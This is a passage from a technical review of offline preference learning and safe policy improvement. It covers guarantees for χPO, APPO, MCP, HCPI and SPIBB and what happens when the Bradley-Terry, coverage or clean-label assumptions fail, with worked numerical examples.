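Wang and Zhou credit MCP with the best mean performance. Over the 16 settings, this holds for average rank (2.25, against 2.81 for APPO and 2.88 for MR), but APPO has the highest mean success rate at 55.0, followed by MCP at 51.2 and MR at 50.0. Training on the true reward gives a mean of 86.1. Results vary widely by task. MCP and APPO, the two algorithms with a theorem, succeed on the two button tasks, where MR almost never does, and fail on sweep, where MR succeeds 87.5% of the time. On two larger simulated bodies, Ant and Humanoid, MCP had the highest return of the three and APPO the lowest.

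The programs that produced these scores differ from the algorithms in the theorems. APPO's practical version uses the stored next state in place of a transition model, and adds a second value network and a reward for randomness in the policy. Its setting corresponds to λ ≈ 33 in the theorem's objective, which would cover only targets with C_tr below 33. The coin-tossing task above exceeds that limit after six steps. MCP's practical version adds a term that pulls the policy towards the stored actions, simulates only about two steps ahead, and returns the last policy instead of the mixture. Wang and Zhou adjust its penalty weights for each dataset. For drawer-open and sweep-into, the scores in the main comparison equal the best scores in their test of different weights. If they chose the weights by success in the simulator, they used trial runs that an offline user wouldn't have.

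### Which algorithm was first?

Huang and colleagues describe χPO as the first simple, general-purpose algorithm for offline alignment that is provably robust to over-optimization. Their setting has one response per prompt, so there are no dynamics to learn. Kang and Oh claim the first algorithm for offline preference-based reinforcement learning with both a statistical guarantee and a practical implementation. Wang and Zhou say theirs is the first that is provably sample-efficient and tractable under partial coverage when the dynamics are unknown.

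Taken literally, the last two claims conflict. Wang and Zhou list APPO as needing either known dynamics or an assumption about value functions, but only a preliminary version of APPO needs known dynamics. The main algorithm estimates them from data. MCP is still new in working without a value class, though this adds the term M_P. Wang and Zhou also contrast their sample size of order 1/ε² with 1/ε⁴ for APPO. The 1/ε⁴ figure counts APPO's unlabelled trajectories, while the number of human judgements grows like 1/ε² for both.

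"Tractable" in these claims means that standard gradient methods can carry out each step, but neither paper proves that these methods find the required minimum. Training times are moderate. On one graphics card, 100,000 training steps took 33.5 minutes for MCP, 36.8 for APPO and 22.7 for MR.

### How often the guarantee held

All four theorems guarantee that the shortfall is at most ε for at least a share 1 − δ of datasets. Testing this would require drawing many datasets from a problem with known rewards, running the algorithm on each, and counting how often the shortfall exceeds ε. The four papers instead report average win rates, success rates or returns, usually over three or five random seeds. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so there is no numerical value of ε to compare results with.

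In Barla and colleagues' simulation with twenty responses, PEPO found the best response in all five runs at every ensemble size they tested. This is the closest result to a count of successes and failures, but five successes in five runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

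## What remains of the guarantee when people's choices do not fit the assumed model?

The theorems behind FREEHAND, χPO, PEPO, APPO and MCP assume that one true reward produces every label through a known curve, and that the algorithm's model can express that reward. People can violate these assumptions in four ways. Their choices may follow a different curve, the model may be unable to express their reward, they may disagree with one another, or their preferences may form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a.

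### A different curve

Suppose annotators click at random on one pair in five and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. A response whose reward is higher by z then wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8σ(z), which never exceeds 90%. A bad response with reward 5 below that of a loses to a 89% of the time instead of 99%, so an algorithm that assumes the logistic curve estimates the gap as only 2.1. The lead of b over a shrinks much less, from a true value of 0.40 to an estimated 0.32. Relative to a baseline that always gives a, a policy that gives b on nine prompts in ten and the bad response on the tenth has a true performance of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.14, but its performance under the fitted reward is +0.07.

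The proof for FREEHAND fails at its first step, which shows that the confidence set contains the true reward. With random clicks, the expected likelihood ratio is no longer 1. For the candidate that puts the bad response at −2.1, it is about 2.5 for each comparison of that response with a, and the product grows exponentially. The log-likelihood of the true reward falls behind that candidate's by about 0.2 per comparison. After about 60 comparisons, the gap typically exceeds the slack of 12.2 from the grid example, and the confidence set no longer contains the true reward. Further data only narrow the set around the wrong value.

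### A reward outside the class

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards 0, 1 and −1, and the reward model can only represent rewards that rise or fall in proportion to length. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of short with medium. The fitted slope is about 1, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.14, so even a pessimistic algorithm scores the long answer at least 1.7 above the short one and returns the long answer, which is the worst of the three. The same step of the proof fails, because the true reward is outside the model class and so can't be in the confidence set.

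χPO can avoid this particular failure. Its penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy gives long answers, which doesn't involve the reward class. Its proof also shows how misfit affects the bound. As Huang and colleagues set it out, the Bradley-Terry model and realizability serve to bound m, the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on pairs like the stored ones. The remaining steps then give a shortfall of order

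$$\sqrt{C\,m}+\beta C+\frac{m}{\beta},$$

where C is the target's coverage coefficient. With a correct model, m shrinks like 1/n. With a wrong one it stops at a floor. If 1% of the pairs in the random-click example compare the bad response with a, they contribute 0.01 × 2.86² ≈ 0.08 to m. For C = 10 and the best β, the bound then never falls below about 0.9, ignoring constants. *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes a similar route for preference learning in general and adds terms for the approximation error to its consistency guarantees.

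A richer class can repair this kind of misfit. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes it from a more fundamental kind, in which no reward explains the choices.

### Annotators who disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators like detail and assign rewards of 0, 2 and 4 to the short, medium and long answers. The other 30% prefer brevity and assign 0, −2 and −4. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a randomly chosen annotator makes each comparison.

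| Comparison | Majority | Minority | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium preferred to short | 88.1% | 11.9% | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| long preferred to medium | 88.1% | 11.9% | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| long preferred to short | 98.2% | 1.8% | 69.3% | 0.81 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences in reward, so the first two rows should add up to the third. They add up to 1.26, which would mean that long beats short 78% of the time instead of 69%, so no single reward fits all three rows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states more generally that a family of models may explain every individual and still fail to explain the population.

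The best-fitting reward then depends on which pairs people compared. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the long answer's reward is 0.97 higher than the short one's. The difference is 1.26 if the data contain only the first two kinds of comparison, and 0.81 if they contain only the third. Two companies could therefore collect unlimited labels from the same population and still learn different rewards, if they used different mixes of comparisons. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) removes this dependence by defining the scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds with equal weight on every pair, which gives a difference of 0.96 here. The resulting scores still give the wrong probabilities.

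The ranking survives in this example because the two tastes are exact opposites. It can reverse when the minority feels more strongly. Suppose a new response's reward is 1.5 higher than the old one's for 70% of people and 5 lower for the other 30%. The new response wins 57% of pooled comparisons, so the fitted model puts its reward 0.30 higher. But averaged over people, its reward is 0.45 lower (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.45). The last step of the proof, which turns choice probabilities into reward differences, also fails here, because even exact pooled probabilities don't determine the average reward.

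*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) rules out separating the groups and fitting a reward to each in datasets where users are anonymous and may each supply only one comparison. Separating them becomes possible if a few annotators each label thousands of pairs, but the labels then lack the independence that the proof also requires.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Disagreement can produce a circle of preferences even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups give their first, second and third choices rewards of 4, 2 and 0. One group ranks a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the last c, a, b. In the pooled data, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 59% of the time. Any single reward would make the log-odds around the circle sum to zero, but here they sum to 1.13. So r* doesn't exist, which leaves J undefined, along with the difference J(π_target) − J(π̂) that the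 guarantee is supposed to bound.

An algorithm will still return a policy. With 1,000 comparisons of a with b, 1,000 of b with c and only 10 of c with a, the best-fitting reward is about 0.7 higher for a than for c. The algorithm therefore returns a, even though most people prefer c to a.

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier evidence of circular preferences in human decisions and note that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. That figure is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because even if the model were perfectly correct, nobody could predict more than 70% of the labels on pairs whose rewards differ by 0.85. They also trained a model that reads both responses together. It was more accurate on reasoning tasks than a reward model trained on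 the same data (80.7% against 74.2% for one base model, and 94.8% against 87.8% for another), with small differences elsewhere. Circular preferences are unlikely to explain a gain on maths and coding problems, where answers are mostly right or wrong. Better generalisation, which Ye and colleagues also suggest, seems more plausible.

### Winning comparisons instead of earning reward

An alternative is to drop the reward and work with the preference function P*(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that people prefer y to y′ for prompt x. A policy's performance then depends on a rival, and equals the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the rival's. (This win rate is a different quantity from mean reward, even when a reward exists.) The goal is the policy whose worst win rate over all rivals is highest:

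$$\pi_{\text{eq}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P^*(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, also called the minimax winner. Because the game is symmetric, no rival beats it more than half the time. In the circular example, the equilibrium gives a, b and c each a third of the time, and every rival wins 50% of the time against it. Always giving a is worse, because a rival that always gives c beats it 59% of the time. If a Bradley-Terry reward exists, always giving the response with the highest reward is an equilibrium.

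The offline algorithm of Ye and colleagues applies pessimism to this game. It works like FREEHAND, but its confidence set contains preference functions instead of rewards, and the worst case also runs over all rivals. Both players pay a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. Write V(π̂) for the learned policy's true penalised value against its strongest rival. The equilibrium has a value of ½, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

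$$\tfrac12-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

|𝒬| is the number of candidate preference functions, which must include the true one. The bound has explicit constants and no factor of κ, because the proof never converts probabilities into rewards. With 10,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, n = 100,000 and C = 10, the right-hand side is about 0.2. If the penalties are negligible, no rival then wins more than about 70% of the time.

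The demanding part is C, which compares a candidate preference function's error on the data with its error when the equilibrium policy plays against a rival. It takes the worst case over all rivals, so data that cover one good policy are no longer enough. Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet this condition. They cite an earlier RLHF run in which responses became on average more than e²⁵ times as likely as under the starting model, and they measured a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which served as the data-collecting policy for the other. These figures describe probabilities of whole responses, while C measures errors of preference functions and can be much smaller if the class of functions generalises well. But C is not guaranteed to be small, and Ye and colleagues turn to collecting new labels during training.

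Huang and colleagues prove that some such condition is unavoidable. They construct two problems in which the data cover an equilibrium policy with a coefficient of at most 2, and the algorithm knows that one of two preference functions is correct. Every algorithm still has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of them, for any number of comparisons. (The duality gap is four times the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate exceeds one half.)

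Suppose the data contain only comparisons of a with b, which people like equally. Two sets of preferences fit these data equally well. In the first, an unseen response c always beats b but loses to a 75% of the time, so always giving a is an equilibrium. In the second, a and b swap roles, so always giving b is an equilibrium. The safest choice is to give each response a third of the time, but a rival that always gives c still wins 58% of the time. If preferences came from a reward, c wouldn't matter here, because the data would measure the difference in reward between a and b. In a game, the quality of a also depends on how it does against responses that nobody compared.

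For a positive result, Huang and colleagues offer an iterative version of χPO. It fits a preference function by least squares and then improves a policy over many rounds, each time scoring responses by how often they would beat the current policy's. Each update keeps the χ² penalty. With n labelled and u unlabelled pairs, the duality gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

$$\min_{C\ge1}\Big\{\text{miss}(C)+C\Big(\frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt u}+\frac{\log(|\Pi||\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\sqrt n}\Big)\Big\}.$$

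V bounds the reward differences that the policies imply, and |Π| is the number of policies. miss(C) is the advantage of the strongest rival overall over the strongest rival within χ²-divergence C of the reference policy. The bound is useful if some rival that is nearly the strongest against the learned policy stays close to the data. In the example with the unseen c, no such rival does, so miss(C) stays large. If the data cover all policies with coefficient C, miss(C) is zero. Huang and colleagues state that this case requires C/ε² comparisons, but a bound proportional to C/√n implies C²/ε².

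The older condition for such games is unilateral coverage, which requires the data to cover every situation in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) calls it necessary and sufficient for any meaningful guarantee in multi-agent games. It can be necessary only in the worst case, because Huang and colleagues' condition is weaker. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that with a KL penalty, unilateral coverage also suffices for the equilibrium of the fitted game, since small errors in the fitted preferences move that equilibrium only slightly. Users can hardly check whether their data meet this condition, because it refers to an equilibrium that nobody knows before solving the problem, an objection raised in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026).

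### Corrupted and privatised labels

Some choices do not fit the assumed model because the labels are bad, rather than because of how people's preferences are structured. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers two kinds of bad label. In Huber corruption, each label has probability α of coming from an arbitrary unknown distribution. In randomised response, a privacy method, each label is flipped with known probability 1/(1 + e^ν), so that no single label reveals what its annotator thinks. A smaller ν gives more privacy because more labels are flipped. At ν = 1, 27% are.

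Their algorithm changes χPO's loss. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one bad label that contradicts a confident prediction can have a large effect. Zhou and colleagues use the squared difference between predicted probability and label, which is never more than 1. They also multiply the flipped labels, coded as ±1, by F = (e^ν + 1)/(e^ν − 1), which restores the correct average. If corruption happens before the privacy step, the shortfall from a target is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

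$$e^{2r_{\max}}\frac{V}{r_{\max}}\sqrt{C}\left(F\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\alpha}\right).$$

If labels are corrupted after they are privatized, √α becomes √(αF). Privacy alone only increases the amount of data needed. At ν = 1, F is 2.16, so about 4.7 times as many comparisons are enough to offset it. Unknown corruption adds a term to the bound that more data cannot remove. With 1% bad labels, r_max = V = 1 and C = 10, this term is about 7.4 × 3.2 × 0.1 ≈ 2.3, which exceeds the whole range of rewards. Zhou and colleagues believe that α could replace √α, which would reduce the term to 0.23. This is plausible because 1% bad labels change any pair's choice probability by at most one percentage point.

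The random clickers in the first example fit this noise model with α = 0.2. The dissenting 30% in the example with opposed tastes also fit it if we take the majority's reward as the true one, and the minority's preferences then count as corruption.

Under the model, every label has the same chance of being bad. This excludes an attacker who corrupts all labels on a few chosen pairs, or one who alters prompts or responses. The clean labels must still follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that the policy class can express. Zhou and colleagues drop that requirement in a version for general preferences, which needs the same coverage as iterative χPO and keeps a term in √α. Another version protects prompts and responses as well as labels, but it has to sample from a distribution over all policies, and they regard it as a theoretical benchmark rather than a usable algorithm.

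### A weaker benchmark

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, ask what DPO and its relatives achieve without assuming a reward at the outset. An earlier lower bound shows that these methods can't reach the equilibrium policy in general, so Agarwal and colleagues choose a target that they can reach. Let μ be the base policy in the loss, usually the reference policy, and let ω be the label, coded as 1 if people prefer y to y′ and −1 otherwise. The benchmark π⋆ is a policy in the class that satisfies

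$$\log\frac{\pi^\star(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi^\star(y'|x)}{\mu(y'|x)}=\arg\min_v\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(\omega v)\,\big|\,x,y,y'\big]$$

for every prompt and every pair of responses, where ℓ is the training loss. In words, π⋆ has the lowest possible expected loss on each pair separately, so it doesn't depend on how often each pair occurs.

Their theorem bounds the KL divergence of the learned policy π̂ from π⋆, averaged over prompts:

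$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\xi}{c_\mu}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\xi}{c_\mu}}+\frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\xi}{c_\mu}.$$

Here ξ is the learned policy's excess loss, c_μ is the curvature of the loss around π⋆, C is a coverage coefficient for π⋆, and R is a bound on the differences in log-ratios. Since ξ typically shrinks like 1/√n, the first two terms shrink like n^(−1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as much data.

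The benchmark π⋆ is worth reaching when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is DPO's logistic loss, and μ is the reference policy. In that case, π⋆ is the best KL-penalised policy, and its true performance is at least as good as the reference policy's. The size of any improvement depends on the strength of the penalty. If μ is uniform instead, π⋆ is much less attractive because it starts from equal weight on every possible string of text.

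In the harder cases, π⋆ may not exist, because its log-ratio differences must add up across pairs, just as rewards do. With the logistic loss, the opposed groups would require 0.63 + 0.63 to equal 0.81, which is impossible. The squared loss, which IPO uses, replaces log-odds with 2p − 1, where p is the choice probability, and would require 0.30 + 0.30 to equal 0.39, which is also impossible. Circular preferences rule out π⋆ under both losses. The theorem therefore replaces the Bradley-Terry assumption with a similar one that depends on the loss. The final version of the paper requires this assumption to hold only approximately.

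The experiments illustrate the role of curvature. Agarwal and colleagues trained a summarisation model with 770 million parameters, using each loss with each choice of μ. Both logistic variants improved until about step 2,000 and then collapsed, while the squared-loss variants stayed stable. At the end of training, they measured R ≈ 73 and c_μ ≈ 0.0007 for the logistic loss, against R ≈ 5 and c_μ = 2 for the squared loss. With R = 73, the factor e^R/2 is above 10³¹, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the policy that DPO produced. However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of choice, in which the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward difference.

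### What a user can check

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts with the question of when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities. For three responses A, B and C to one prompt, a user can test this by checking whether the log-odds of A over B and of B over C sum to the log-odds of A over C. In the example with opposed groups, it takes about 260 comparisons of each pair before the discrepancy reaches two standard errors. Many datasets can't support this test. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, some Bradley-Terry reward fits any choice probabilities, and a misfit can show up only when the reward model has to generalise across prompts. A user can then compare the model's predicted shares with the observed shares on held-out pairs, or see whether a model that reads both responses together predicts those labels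 better.

Agreement between annotators is easy to measure, but it may not distinguish noisy choices from differing preferences. Suppose a response wins 70% of its comparisons. Everyone may share one reward and choose with some noise, or 70% of people may always prefer this response and 30% never. Two random annotators agree 58% of the time in both cases. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the cases, provided the person doesn't just repeat a remembered answer. The two answers match 58% of the time if the choices are noisy, but always match if each person's preference is fixed. Identifiers that link each annotator's labels across many pairs can also help distinguish the cases.

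No check of this kind detects an error that all annotators share. Suppose response c contains a false claim that nobody notices, so everyone judges its reward to be 1 but would judge it to be −1 if they knew. Response c then wins 73% of its comparisons with a and 65% with b. The log-odds still add across pairs, repeated answers are as consistent as for any other pair, and with enough data a pessimistic algorithm returns c. The algorithm's guarantee is correct for the reward that people applied. Finding the error requires checking the claim itself or observing what happens to people who rely on it.

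## How is improvement over a baseline guaranteed when rewards are observed?

When a system records the reward itself, such as a click on an advertisement or the score in a game, an algorithm doesn't have to infer rewards from choices, so it avoids the problems caused by mixed tastes, circular preferences and the wrong choice curve. It still has to decide, from data that an older policy collected, whether a new policy would do at least as well as the baseline. One of the two main approaches is to estimate the new policy's performance and test whether it meets that standard. Tests that use preferences in place of rewards build on this approach. The other is to let the new policy differ from the baseline only where the data are plentiful.

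High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), an algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, uses the first approach. Given a required performance level and a failure probability δ, it uses a fifth of the stored trajectories to pick a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

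### Judging a policy by another policy's data

The test has to estimate how the candidate would perform although nobody has run it. HCPI does this by importance weighting. It takes each trajectory's total reward R(τ), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by how much more likely the candidate π is to take the recorded actions than the data-collecting policy μ:

$$X=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

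The product equals the ratio of the whole trajectory's probabilities under the two policies, because the environment's own transition probabilities cancel. X is therefore right on average:

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}[X]=\sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}=J(\pi).$$

Suppose a one-step task has two actions, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. The data-collecting policy takes the better action 20% of the time, and the candidate would take it 60% of the time. Records of the better action get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and records of the other action get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is the candidate's average reward.

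The calculation needs the data-collecting policy's probabilities but no model of the environment. It also needs that policy to have tried every action the candidate might take. If it never tried one of them, the estimate leaves out whatever that action would earn. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that its lower bound still holds in this case. Rescaled rewards are never negative, so leaving some out can only make the estimate too low and the test stricter.

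### One candidate, one test

If HCPI tested two bad candidates on the same data, each could pass by luck with probability δ, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 2δ. A policy search considers far more candidates. With 100 bad candidates and independent tests at δ = 0.05, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and simply maximising a fitted reward fails for the same reason.

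Splitting the data solves the problem because the test trajectories are independent of a candidate chosen using only the training fifth. The lower bound is then too high for at most a fraction δ of possible test sets, whichever candidate the search picked and however many it rejected. But the guarantee covers only one attempt. If the candidate fails and the user tries another on the same four fifths, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is too high can again reach 2δ.

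The guarantee holds regardless of how the search is done. HCPI uses the training data to predict which policies would pass the later test, and picks the one with the highest estimated performance. With few trajectories, it tends to pick a policy that looks excellent on the training data but then fails the test. To prevent this, HCPI can restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and set the mixing weight by cross-validation. With equal weights, if the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

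A user can test several candidates if each test is stricter. *Policy Learning with Abstention* takes this approach for one-step decisions between two treatments. It tests k candidates at a failure probability of δ/k each and returns the first that passes. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, each test is allowed a 1% failure probability, which roughly doubles the data needed to detect a given improvement. Each candidate comes from a learner that abstains where near-optimal policies disagree and leaves those cases to the baseline. A higher bonus for abstaining gives a more cautious candidate.

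The test in *Policy Learning with Abstention* also bounds the difference between candidate and baseline directly. In the HCPI experiments, the required level was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can meet it and still be worse than the initial policy. In simulations with δ = 0.05, the error rate of the abstaining method stayed at or below 5%. The method found improvements more often than two versions of HCPI when it had 1,000 or more records, but a single candidate that never abstained did better with 500 or fewer.

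### Three lower bounds

Most weighted returns are small and a few are enormous, which makes their mean hard to bound. HCPI can use any of three methods to bound it.

The first is a concentration inequality, which holds exactly for every sample size. It replaces every X above a threshold c by c. With Ȳ and V as the mean and variance of the n resulting values, the inequality is

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

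Cutting off large values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the reduced mean is also a lower bound on J(π). A lower threshold c discards more real reward but makes the last term smaller. HCPI chooses c using a twentieth of the test data and computes the bound from the rest.

Thomas and colleagues compared this inequality with older ones on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They had 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The mean weighted return was 0.191, the largest observed was 316, and the largest possible was more than a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't be negative. A version that uses the sample variance gave −129,703. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value, gave 0.055, and the inequality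 with a threshold gave 0.154.

The other two methods are approximations. Student's t-test treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed, an assumption that becomes accurate as the sample grows. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and derives the bound from the spread of their averages, with corrections for bias and skew. The true failure rate can exceed δ with either method, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". They measured how often each 95% bound was too high in 100,000 trials on a skewed (gamma) distribution, with 20 to 2,000 samples.

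| Lower bound | Why it holds | Measured error rate (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | exact for any sample size | 0 |
| t-test | average close to normal in large samples | below 5% in small samples, then approaching 5% |
| Bootstrap | spread of the resampled averages resembles the true spread | close to 5% throughout |

The largest of 100,000 draws from the gamma distribution is typically about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in mountain car was about 1,650 times the mean. The bootstrap's good results in this simulation therefore don't show how it behaves with more extreme tails.

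### The cost of long tasks

The weights are products, so they quickly become much more variable as tasks get longer. Suppose the data-collecting policy picks between two actions with a fair coin toss, and the candidate takes action 1 with probability 0.6. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 50 steps, a trajectory that took action 1 every time has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100, while a typical one has a weight of about 0.36.

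The number of trajectories needed grows roughly with the mean squared weight, which is 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 7 here, small enough to be practical. But if the candidate takes action 1 with probability 0.8, the mean squared weight is 1.36⁵⁰, or about 4.8 million. HCPI can thus certify a small change to a policy over a long task or a large change over a short one, but rarely a large change over a long task. Treating a whole text response as one action doesn't help, because the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is still the product of the ratios for each token.

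### Tests on a gridworld, mountain car and marketing

Thomas and colleagues ran HCPI with δ = 0.05. On mountain car, the version that used a concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It certified improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search used the cross-validated mixtures. The t-test version needed less data, and the bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

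An incremental version called Daedalus keeps collecting trajectories with the best policy certified so far and repeats the procedure. It was tested on mountain car, a 4 × 4 gridworld and a marketing task, based on data from a Fortune 20 company, in which the policy chooses advertisements for website visitors. Marketing rewards are sparse. In a nearly identical task with another company's data, only 0.38% of decisions led to a click when the policy chose evenly between two groups of advertisements. Even so, 3,000 episodes were enough to certify an improvement with the concentration inequality.

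The bootstrap again needed the least data, in some cases only 50 trajectories. Collecting data with improved policies, as Daedalus does, also helped. With 200 trajectories on mountain car, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached a mean return of about 0.6 using a single batch and between 0.7 and 0.86 using Daedalus.

No version wrongly certified a policy in the gridworld or marketing task, though the marketing result comes from only ten trials. The error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the search mostly proposed policies that were better than the baseline, so the test had few chances to err. The 5% limit has to hold even if every candidate is bad.

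### Running the procedure again and again

The 2015 paper bounded the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, capped at 1, which is the sum of the rounds' failure probabilities of δ each. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

If the rounds were independent, the probability of at least one failure in 20 rounds would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. But the rounds share training data, so they aren't independent, and Thomas leaves open whether the 64% bound still holds. A user who wants to limit this probability to 5% over all 20 rounds can set δ to 0.0025 in each. With the concentration inequality, each test then needs about 1.8 times as much data as at δ = 0.05. If the number of rounds is unknown, halving δ each round (2.5%,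 1.25% and so on) also keeps the total below 5%.

This arithmetic requires each test to be valid on its own. The version of Daedalus that was analysed discards its test data whenever it adopts a new policy. The version used in the experiments keeps the data, so the trajectories used to test a later candidate have already influenced the choice of that candidate. The guarantee for this version is therefore exact only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small compared with the conservatism of the concentration inequality.

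### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, take the second route. Their algorithm, SPIBB, needs no separate test. (The "bootstrapping" in its name means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.) It works in environments with finitely many states and has three steps:

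1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data, and estimate rewards and transition probabilities from these records.
2. For every pair that occurs fewer than N times, fix the action's probability at the baseline's value.
3. Among all policies that meet this condition, return the one that performs best in the estimated environment.

In the earlier example, the three responses a, b and c have true rewards 0, 0.4 and −1. Now the rewards are observed. The baseline gives a 90% of the time, b 9% and c 1%, so 1,000 runs contain about 900, 90 and 10 records of each. With N = 50, SPIBB keeps c at 1%, whatever rewards its ten records show. It moves the other 99% to whichever of a and b has the higher average observed reward. If that is b, performance rises from 0.026 to 0.386.

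The theorem concerns a baseline that also collected the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy π̂ satisfies J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

Here π_b is the baseline, V_max is a bound on the size of total discounted rewards, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Ĵ is performance in the estimated environment. The first term covers errors in the estimated environment, and the bracket subtracts the estimated improvement over the baseline. The factor 2^|S| appears because an action might lead to any set of states.

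For a small problem, take 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. To limit the loss to ζ = 0.1 without counting on any estimated improvement, N has to be

$$N=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}=1{,}280{,}000\times 24.9\approx 32\text{ million}.$$

SPIBB would copy the baseline for any pair with fewer than 32 million records. With about 8 million records per pair, an estimated improvement of 0.2 would reduce ζ to zero, which would guarantee no loss.

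Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB with thresholds such as 10 or 20. At N = 20, the first term of ζ for the small problem is about 126, but total rewards can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative and the evidence for SPIBB at such thresholds is experimental. They generated 100,000 datasets on a gridworld with 25 states and looked at the worst 1% of outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated environment often fell far below the baseline, sometimes even with large datasets, because it exploited actions that appeared only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except with low thresholds and only ten trajectories. HCPI was also nearly safe, but Laroche and colleagues ran it with δ = 0.9, the setting that performed best. If this δ is a failure probability, the test allowed up to a 90% chance of failure.

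The advantage of SPIBB depends on how good the baseline is. In random environments with a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and did better than SPIBB on average. With a baseline close to optimal, only SPIBB avoided large losses in the worst 1% of cases. A version with a neural network and approximate counts, which the theorem doesn't cover, improved on the baseline in a simulated helicopter task. The same network without SPIBB did worse than the baseline on average.

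A variant of SPIBB can give rare actions less probability than the baseline does, but never more. In the example, it could drop c altogether. No theorem covers this variant, but it did better than the original rule in most experiments. This is probably because a competent baseline seldom takes bad actions, so rare actions are often bad. The original rule did slightly better when a uniformly random policy collected the gridworld data.

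### Fewer records, or a different rule

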